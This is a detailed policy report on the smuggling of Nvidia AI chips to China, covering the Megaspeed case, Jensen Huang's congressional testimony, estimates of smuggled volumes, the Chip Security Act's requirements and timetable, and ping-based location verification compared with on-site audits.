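Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. The US government is conducting a criminal investigation of the company but had announced no charges as of November 17, 2026.

The Justice and Commerce Departments published a timeline that day. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

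The suspicion that Megaspeed's chips went to China comes mainly from a count by Bloomberg, which Epoch AI used in its study. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 chips, mostly Blackwells, would be worth about $1.7 billion. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia had not visited, so Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China ranges from none to all of them. The chips that stayed in Malaysia could still have served Chinese customers over the internet, which was generally legal at the time.

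### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Nvidia had long played down diversion. When Singapore became its second-largest source of revenue by location in 2024, the company said that customers used Singapore for invoicing and that less than 2 percent of fiscal 2025 revenue came from goods shipped there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. That explains the revenue figure but not where the chips ended up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was once certain that nobody was smuggling the company's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

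Huang changed his position in the first week of December 2026. On December 1 he answered questions from members of two House committees behind closed doors for 11 hours. Gregory Meeks said afterward that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

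Huang did not concede that Nvidia had known about it. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. When Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying, he answered that he still believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

Huang's account of why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed also changed. The House committee's Republicans reported that on December 1 he could not recall or did not know the reason. Two days later, according to Mollman, he told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some boxes during data-center inspections. Nvidia also points out that the government never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent an "is informed" letter about it, but by Huang's own account, Nvidia's inspectors had reason to be suspicious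 without either.

Huang's admission removes the dispute over whether smuggling happens. It adds nothing to what is known about the quantity.

### Did Chinese laboratories train on smuggled chips?

There is less public evidence about who uses the smuggled chips. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. The other 20 may have been trained on legally sold chips, because Nvidia sold China large numbers of A800s, H800s and H20s when the rules allowed it.

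Most of the accusations concern DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that US officials were then investigating whether it had obtained restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Some coverage connected the three men charged in Singapore to DeepSeek. But K. Shanmugam, a Singaporean minister, said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that his government did not know for certain whether they had gone further.

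In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells abroad legally, but having them in China without a license would almost certainly mean that someone had smuggled them. The claim rests on one unnamed official. DeepSeek's technical report on an earlier model, V3, lists 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, but it doesn't show which chips trained the later model.

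### How many chips?

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they extrapolate from known cases. In 2023, CNAS forecast that China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if it tried. It later estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. To produce the later estimate, CNAS simulated the shell-company and cloud-company routes many times, each time drawing different values for inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders.

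As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many restricted chips reached China through 2025. It counted them in "H100-equivalents", which weight each chip by its computing speed relative to an H100, so a B200 counts as a little over two.

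One method of estimating the total starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Indictments and news reports describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of them. In a smaller case involving a company called Hao Global, 1,776 H100s are thought to have reached China, according to the plea deal. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

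The detection rate is the main source of error. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If the known cases are 10 percent of all smuggling, the total is 1.5 million. If they are 25 percent, it is 600,000, and if they are 80 percent, it is just under 190,000. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

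The other method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). Sales per dealer are the larger source of uncertainty, because the top of that range is about 60 times the bottom. Journalists who interview dealers can establish that a market exists, but they rarely see a dealer's accounts.

The supply-side method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the dealer method gives 700,000. Epoch AI combined them into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on China and technology, extended the CNAS estimate into 2025 and got a cumulative total of 452,000. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the yearly figures, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

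| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three sets of estimates are less independent than they look. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its dealer estimate. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumed a larger share of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models.

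Smuggling may also show up in trade statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries often record the same trade differently, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling. Some of these servers may also be among those in the known cases, so adding this figure to the other totals could count them twice.

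### Compared with China's legal supply

Around one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis. CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is much smaller than the number imported legally, but the legal imports were mostly the weaker H800s and H20s. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing capacity for training models that China acquired that year, with a range from 1 to 40 percent. For running models, the median estimate was 6 percent.

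The share appears to have grown. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding its estimates of smuggled chips gives the following shares of the total:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | About 20 percent |
| 660,000 (median) | About 35 percent |
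| 1.6 million (high) | About 57 percent |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total higher, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, because it includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. Smuggled chips would be about 16 percent of that total if ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is right.

These estimates all stop at the end of 2025. Smuggling rose that year partly because the United States restricted the H20 in April, and the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China illegally over the next three months. Since then, the United States has opened a legal route for the H200, and prosecutors have broken up several large smuggling operations. Both could reduce smuggling, but the H200 route does not help buyers who want Blackwells.

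## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to require what the bill calls "chip security mechanisms", which are ways of checking that exported AI chips have not ended up in China or another embargoed country. These could be anything from an auditor's visit to software that tests where a chip is. Commerce would choose which mechanisms to require, so location tracking is one option among several. The first requirements would be due a year after enactment.

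The wording could still change. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had not yet released the final defense bill, which was expected to include the measure. Huizenga's proposed amendment to that bill, dated June 28, 2026, describes in detail how the system would work.

### Which chips and which destinations

A covered chip is a chip that BIS classifies under 3A090 or a computer that it classifies under 4A090. The amendment adds 5A002.z and related ".z" numbers, which BIS gives to products that belong in another category, such as encryption equipment, but also meet the thresholds for AI chips. The definition also includes "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules on a classification technicality. Commerce would have to keep adjusting the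 definition so that it covers only data-center products. Gaming cards, ordinary processors and the chips inside network switches are excluded.

The requirement would apply when a company exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not apply to chips already smuggled into China, or held legally in a foreign data center, until someone moves or resells them. Exports to close allies would be covered as well as exports to risky places, but Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company. For example, Commerce might accept a yearly statement from an American cloud company in Germany but require both audits and software from a new reseller in Malaysia.

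The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". That means any country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus any other country Commerce adds. Malaysia and Singapore are not under embargo, so the mechanism would not have to detect an illegal transfer between them, even though it could be a step on the way to China.

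The requirement also does not cover remote access. The amendment requires Commerce to study ways of finding out whether a chip "has been illegally diverted or accessed", but the requirement mentions only diversion. A chip that stays in its Malaysian data center while a Chinese company uses it over the internet would pass a location check. A location check also would not help much with an H200 that Nvidia had sold legally to a buyer in Shanghai. The chip would already be in a destination of concern, and knowing its country would not show whether the buyer had passed it to the military.

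### Four kinds of mechanism

In the example of the Malaysian data center with a hundred servers and 800 H200s, the first option would have someone visit the approved site from time to time to audit the chips or take an inventory. The amendment doesn't specify how often, or who would do it.

The second option is a periodic statement, or "attestation", that all 800 chips are accounted for. It could come from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another organization that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must also be satisfied that the American company or its subsidiary has continuous, secure control of the chips, including when they need repair or disposal. This would suit the large American cloud companies, which run their own data centers abroad. The wording is unclear for a Malaysian operator. Commerce could declare it reliable, but the control condition mentions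 only American companies and their subsidiaries. That could mean that a reliable foreign operator is exempt from the condition, or that an American company must still control the chips.

The third option is location verification. Software or firmware on the server answers timed messages from a landmark server, and a fast enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that data centers that stay offline for security reasons, and so couldn't answer such messages, could use audits instead.

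Finally, Commerce could accept any other mechanism, or a combination, that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. One candidate is Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 Nvidia announced it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. If Commerce accepted the software, many large buyers would have little more to do. But the bill would also cover buyers that aren't neoclouds, which Nvidia's requirement leaves out.

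Under the June amendment, Commerce could meet its obligations with audits and attestations alone, without tagging any chips. Even supporters sometimes describe the bill as stricter than this. Faisal reported that Elizabeth Warren, who backs it, argued that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". FDD Action said in March that the bill would require chip manufacturers to add technical security features. The amendment leaves open who must do the work. It requires Commerce to seek public comments on which kinds of companies the rule should bind, so the duty could fall on the chip designer, the server maker, the buyer or all of them.

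### The timetable

If the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026, Commerce would face these deadlines:

| Time allowed | Latest date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| None | December 20, 2026 | Start assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | July 18, 2027 | Report to Congress with recommendations |
| 270 days | September 16, 2027 | Propose a rule |
| One year | December 20, 2027 | Issue the final rule and require mechanisms |
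| Two years | December 20, 2028 | Assess stronger mechanisms and report on them |
| Two years after that assessment | December 20, 2030 | Decide whether to require the stronger mechanisms |

The July 2027 report would largely determine what the law requires, because the amendment requires mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's recommendations. The mechanisms Commerce recommends must detect smuggling effectively, be technically feasible and cost-effective, and protect American leadership in technology. If Commerce concluded that yearly attestations met that standard, the law would require only those attestations.

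The first rule must also rely on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Commerce couldn't base it on a method that first became practical in 2027. A company might therefore challenge the requirement on the legal ground that location verification didn't yet work in December 2026.

The same report must recommend ways to loosen export controls for countries where chips have these mechanisms. The idea goes back to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Malaysia, for instance, might get relief from the license requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026. But the amendment only requires recommendations and doesn't guarantee any country easier access.

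Commerce would have 95 days between the proposed rule and the final one to read comments and make changes. It would also have to work out how the checks could operate in countries whose laws restrict the transfer of data abroad. The amendment sets no separate grace period for companies, since the requirement is due on the same day as the final rule. It also sets no penalty if Commerce is late.

For the second stage, Commerce would have to study how easily smugglers could defeat each mechanism and what doing so on a large scale would cost them. It would also have to consider whether stronger mechanisms would slow the chips down or create new security holes. It would repeat the assessment every year for three more years, until December 2031. If each assessment started a new two-year period, Commerce could impose the last improvements as late as December 2033. It could also decide not to require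 any improvements.

### Powers, limits and the waiver

The amendment would let Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a register of chips with their locations and current users. To fill the register, Commerce could demand information from almost anyone involved with the chips, including designers, sellers, shippers and the companies that guard them. Commerce would not have to use any of these powers. Breaking the new rules would count as a violation of the 2018 export control act and carry the same penalties.

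The bill would not oblige Commerce to require a "kill switch", which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. Nor would Commerce have to require location checks that need hardware changes, or anything that reduces a chip's performance or meaningfully weakens its cybersecurity. The mechanisms would not apply to chips inside the United States. TSMC would have no obligations as a manufacturer of other companies' designs, but a company that both designs and makes its chips could not use that exemption.

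These clauses prevent anyone from reading the law as an order to require kill switches, but they don't stop Commerce from requiring them under its other powers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that an early draft of the bill prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. If CSIS read the draft correctly, the bill now protects chip owners less than it did.

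Besides an undue burden on American competitiveness and a conflict with national security, the waiver also requires that Commerce's existing export control powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips that don't need such mechanisms. A complaint from Nvidia about costs would not be enough, but a waiver might be possible if Huawei began selling large numbers of unmonitored chips in Southeast Asia and buyers switched to them. Commerce would make these judgments in consultation with three other departments, and Congress would get advance notice but no vote.

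The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the version the House committee approved, estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention staff for a worldwide audit program, so companies would probably have to arrange most audits themselves.

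The Congressional Budget Office also found that the bill's new mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. The office counted only the duty to supply information to Commerce, because federal budget rules don't treat conditions for getting an export license as mandates. The finding therefore leaves out the cost of auditing chips or adding software to them, and doesn't show that the mechanisms would be cheap.

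### How the bill changed

Huizenga and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with six other members from both parties. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, S. 1705, according to FDD Action.

The original bill was much closer to a tracking mandate. Before export, chipmakers would have had to include technology to verify a chip's location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill defined a chip security mechanism broadly, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical security, but the text published by the House Select Committee on China gave no examples. A later draft in the House Rules Committee's files added a list of examples, beginning with periodic on-site audits. Huizenga also prepared a version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*,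 for the previous year's defense bill.

The bill's main deadline had moved from 180 days to one year by March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the version the Foreign Affairs Committee approved that month. The table also includes the June amendment.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | A choice of mechanisms | A choice of mechanisms |
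| Deadline for it | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | Within 180 days | Mandatory, within one year | Optional |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Requiring them, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

The June amendment weakened the committee's March version in two ways. The March version called for mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the amendment ties them to what Commerce recommends. The amendment also says the final rule "may include", rather than must include, a duty to report failed location checks to BIS. If software could not confirm the location of 40 of the Malaysian company's 800 chips, a rule under the March version would have required someone to tell BIS, after a reasonable time to investigate or fix the problem.

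Without a reporting duty, a company could know for months that chips were missing before BIS found out. BIS could still demand the information for its register, but it would have to know which company to ask. This is a more serious weakness than the choice of mechanisms, because even a perfect location check does little for enforcement if the operator doesn't report the result.

Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said the measure headed for the final defense bill would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". That wording suggests negotiators kept the choice of mechanisms, but it doesn't show whether companies would have to report failed checks.

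### Supporters and opponents

The bill has support from both parties. Brian Mast argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. His argument makes the bill a condition for selling chips abroad, which may explain why members who disagree about how much to sell support it. Huizenga said the bill would carry out recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Ripon Advance reported. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Outside Congress, FDD Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund support the bill. The Washington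 Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* also supports it, citing the dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

The bill's main opponents are trade associations for technology and chip companies. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, they argued in a letter that location verification is untested and needs years of further review. They wanted it "validated at a global deployment scale" before the bill took effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. It also notes that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia itself has called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop".

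Nvidia apparently told Foster in private that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*.

The associations are right that a prototype that works for cooperative owners might fail when smugglers control the machines and try to evade detection. But their objection applies to only one of the four kinds of mechanism. Companies and governments already carry out audits and inventories, so Commerce can be left to choose the mechanism, as the bill provides, without postponing every check for years over doubts about software.

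Other opponents object to putting the chip measures in the defense bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for a defense bill that would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that China's government called the plan to include the three chip bills a threat to global supply chains.

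### Are the audits and deadlines too weak?

Rehman supports the bill's aim but criticizes its drafting, while acknowledging a lack of legal experience. One complaint is that audits need only be "periodic". An operator who knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspections include unannounced visits.

The Super Micro case partly supports this. Prosecutors allege that the brokers relabeled dummy servers before BIS's visit, and they would have had less time to do so without warning. But the dummies were already in place, so surprise alone might not have exposed them. The bill doesn't require auditors to switch machines on or to be independent of the company they inspect. The definition also doesn't bar owners from doing the inventory counts themselves.

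Commerce could fix all of this in its rule, because the word "periodic" still allows it to require visits at short notice, independent auditors and tests of working machines. Unannounced visits by American officials would be harder to arrange, because such visits generally need the host government's cooperation. Singaporean officials, for example, took part in the inspection of Megaspeed. A sales contract that gave private auditors the right to enter at a day's notice might be more practical.

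Rehman also complains that the deadlines are too long. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, about 240,000 H100-equivalents would reach China in the extra 185 days between the original deadline and the current one. That figure is close to an upper limit on the number smuggled because of the delay, since no mechanism would stop all smuggling and the rate may have fallen since 2025.

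A year is probably more time than the simplest checks need. Nvidia is already requiring its software at foreign neoclouds, and BIS put its November 2026 rule into effect while still taking comments. Much of the delay comes from the bill's requirement for a study, a report to Congress, a proposed rule and then a final one. Those steps give smaller chip companies and foreign governments a chance to point out problems that Nvidia might not face. Commerce can also finish before the deadlines, and Rehman wants supporters to press it to do so.

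The wait for stronger mechanisms is harder to defend. By December 2030, Nvidia could have released two to four more generations of chips, and smugglers would have had three years to learn to defeat the first set of checks.

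## Can a chip's location be verified from a distance?

A server can roughly verify a chip's location by timing how fast the chip answers a message, which sets the greatest possible distance between them. Published accuracy figures range from about 30 to 300 km, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China. The method works only while the chip is switched on and connected, and it does not identify who is using the chip.

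### Timing a reply

The Chip Security Act lists this method, which it calls ping-based location verification, among the options for checking exported chips. It needs a landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, and a secret key inside the chip. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses its secret key to compute a signature for that number and sends the signature back.
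3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives.
4. The server checks the signature with the chip's public key, a matching code that can confirm signatures but can't produce them.

The number has to be new each time so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. If the server always sent the same number, a smuggler could record the chip's signature once, ship the chip to China, and leave a cheap computer near the landmark to replay the recording.

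No signal outruns light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to travel out and back, so:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose one of the H200s in the Malaysian data center replies to a landmark in Singapore in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km from the landmark. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least about 25 milliseconds. It can't be elsewhere in mainland China either, because even Hainan, the southern island province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

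Real replies are slower than this limit because light travels through optical fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, cable routes are indirect, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the calculated maximum distance.

An operator can also add delay on purpose, but can't make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. For this reason, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a technical paper on locating rented chips, calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from anywhere within 6,000 km. The chip might be in Shanghai, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested connection. A slow reply proves nothing by itself, but it is a reason to test again or ask questions.

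### From a distance to a location

A single landmark can only place a chip somewhere inside a circle. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical plan that builds on a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, describes how a working system could do this. Each landmark sends about 20 pings (short test messages) to the chip and keeps only the fastest reply, because congestion can only add to the true travel time. The landmarks also ping one another. Because the distances between them are known, these pings show how far internet traffic in that region usually gets in a given time. The system then draws a curve that about 95 percent of those measurements fall under, and uses it to convert a chip's delay into a likely maximum distance.

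The curve gives a much smaller area than the speed-of-light limit does, but it assumes that the chip's traffic takes ordinary routes. Someone with an unusually fast private line could make a chip look closer than it is. No line can beat the speed of light, so the 5-millisecond reply in Singapore would still rule out Shanghai. A regulator would do well to distinguish the two kinds of result, since only the one based on the speed of light amounts to proof.

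The difference matters most near borders. Taipei is about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a landmark in Taipei would need a reply in under 1.7 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou by the speed of light alone. The plan calls for placing landmarks closer together there, and suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals for data centers close to a border.

Ordinary GPS would be a poor substitute elsewhere. People can fake its signals, and the signals often can't get through a data center's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

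### Keys, landmarks and a live connection

The scheme depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key to a computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer location checks in place of a chip in China. Nvidia puts the key on the chip's silicon, and James Petrie, a specialist in hardware security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that removing it would be very difficult. Doing so would take highly specialized tools, which a government could probably obtain.

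*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by a "fingerprint" of its hardware, because stored keys could be extracted. Their prototype recognized individual GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. In practice, the method would have to be as accurate among hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, even when some people are trying to make one chip pass for another.

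Most GPUs also can't connect to the internet directly. An ordinary processor in the same server relays their messages, and the design must prevent that processor from making signatures itself.

Attackers could also target the landmarks, since whoever controls one can report false times. To guard against this, the plan is to use many landmarks run by different providers and combine their results with a method that stays accurate when some are false. The operator also has to open its firewall to the landmarks, because ordinary security settings would block them.

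Finally, the chip has to be online. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that chips can't respond while they are in a shipping container or a warehouse. If a broker diverts servers before anyone installs them, the landmarks never receive a response from those chips. The missing responses are useful only if someone keeps a list of the chips that should have responded.

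With such a list, ordinary failures need not overwhelm investigators. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the Malaysian data center would replace three or four of its 800 chips annually. Network faults would cause more missed replies, but most of the affected chips would reply again once the connection was restored. If 200 chips stopped replying in the same week and did not resume, BIS would have a good reason to visit.

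### Tests and measured accuracy

Researchers have tested the parts of this system separately. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but "rudimentary" prototype on the H100. The prototype shows that a chip already on the market can identify itself and respond to a landmark. The H200 uses the same processor, so it should be able to do the same.

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from studies of ordinary networks. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Kohls and colleagues achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe in 2022 with 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues got similar precision in the United States in 2024 with 450. Both regions have well-connected networks. In countries with fewer connections, traffic between two nearby cities may travel through another country, which makes the delays less informative.

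*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* tested rented AI chips and shows that the precision of a location estimate depends on the landmarks. It narrowed the location of a B200, a recent Blackwell chip, to 79 km in a region with many landmarks, but only to 298 km for a V100, a much older Nvidia chip whose nearest honest landmark was farther away. The technique combines timing with a hardware fingerprint, so it needs no cooperation from the chip's maker. It does need the host's cooperation, because the host could cut the power or refuse to run the test.

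The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a brief in favor of the bill, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, puts it at about 50. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

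| Source | What the figure describes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Best case | About 32 km |
| *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* | Rented B200, many landmarks nearby | 79 km |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | General estimate | About 80 km |
| Foundation for American Innovation | General median | About 97 km |
| Kohls and colleagues | European network, 80 landmarks | About 100 km |
| *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* | Rented V100, landmarks farther away | 298 km |

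Any of these would be accurate enough for a chip in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo. An error of 298 km would be too large in Taiwan or northern Vietnam, and even the best case can't reliably separate two data centers in the same city. The Foundation for American Innovation's claim of "near perfect country-level accuracy" is therefore too strong as a general statement. It would not hold between Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor, which are separated by a narrow strait, though moving a chip across that strait would not bring it any closer to China.

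The prototype weakens one of the industry's objections to the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's staff privately saying "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing.

### Compared with on-site audits

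In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studied the alternatives at CSET with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The three researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software and sending chips in by mail all fell short on security, and some had other faults.

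The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Pings are therefore the better choice for routine monitoring if BIS follows up on the alerts to recover the chips, but the bureau is short of agents.

Pings are cheap because the same landmarks can check every chip in a region. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a lower total, under $1 million over several years with "several dozen" landmarks. Both estimates come from Brass and Aarne, and the size of the network probably accounts for much of the difference. Even $12.5 million a year would be only $12.50 per chip a year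 if spread over a million exported chips, and a single Blackwell sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

| | Ping-based checks | On-site audits |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Landmark servers and firmware | Staff and travel for every visit |
| Frequency | As often as every day | Occasional |
| Coverage | Every supported chip that is online | Usually a sample at one site |
| Chips in storage | Can't detect them | Can find them if inspectors know where to look |
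| Precision | Tens to hundreds of kilometers | The exact rack |
| Main weakness | Stolen keys or false landmark data | Staged sites and forged labels |

The best reason to combine the two methods is that they fail in different ways. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case, for example, had no secret keys and couldn't have signed a random number, which an inspector can test on site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking labels first, then cryptographically verifying the identity of some of the chips while they are switched on. They also advise checking the credentials of whoever receives the inspectors, because prosecutors allege that one Super Micro defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

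Avellar and Grunewald would use pings for continuous monitoring, video calls for periodic confirmation, and physical visits for high-risk buyers or suspicious results. They also support having owners send in chips for inspection more strongly than CSET does. They propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. Embassy staff would still have to recognize a replica or a swapped label, which may be why CSET doubts the method's security.

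Neither method would reveal remote access. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott refers to reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Finding such users requires an audit of a cloud company's customers and how much computing power each one gets.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

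Nvidia already has open-source software, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this. The company announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for data-center operators to monitor their GPUs. It lets them see all their GPUs across sites, watch for faults, and verify cryptographically that the GPUs are intact and genuine, Martin reports. It estimates location from server data and the delay in the servers' communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

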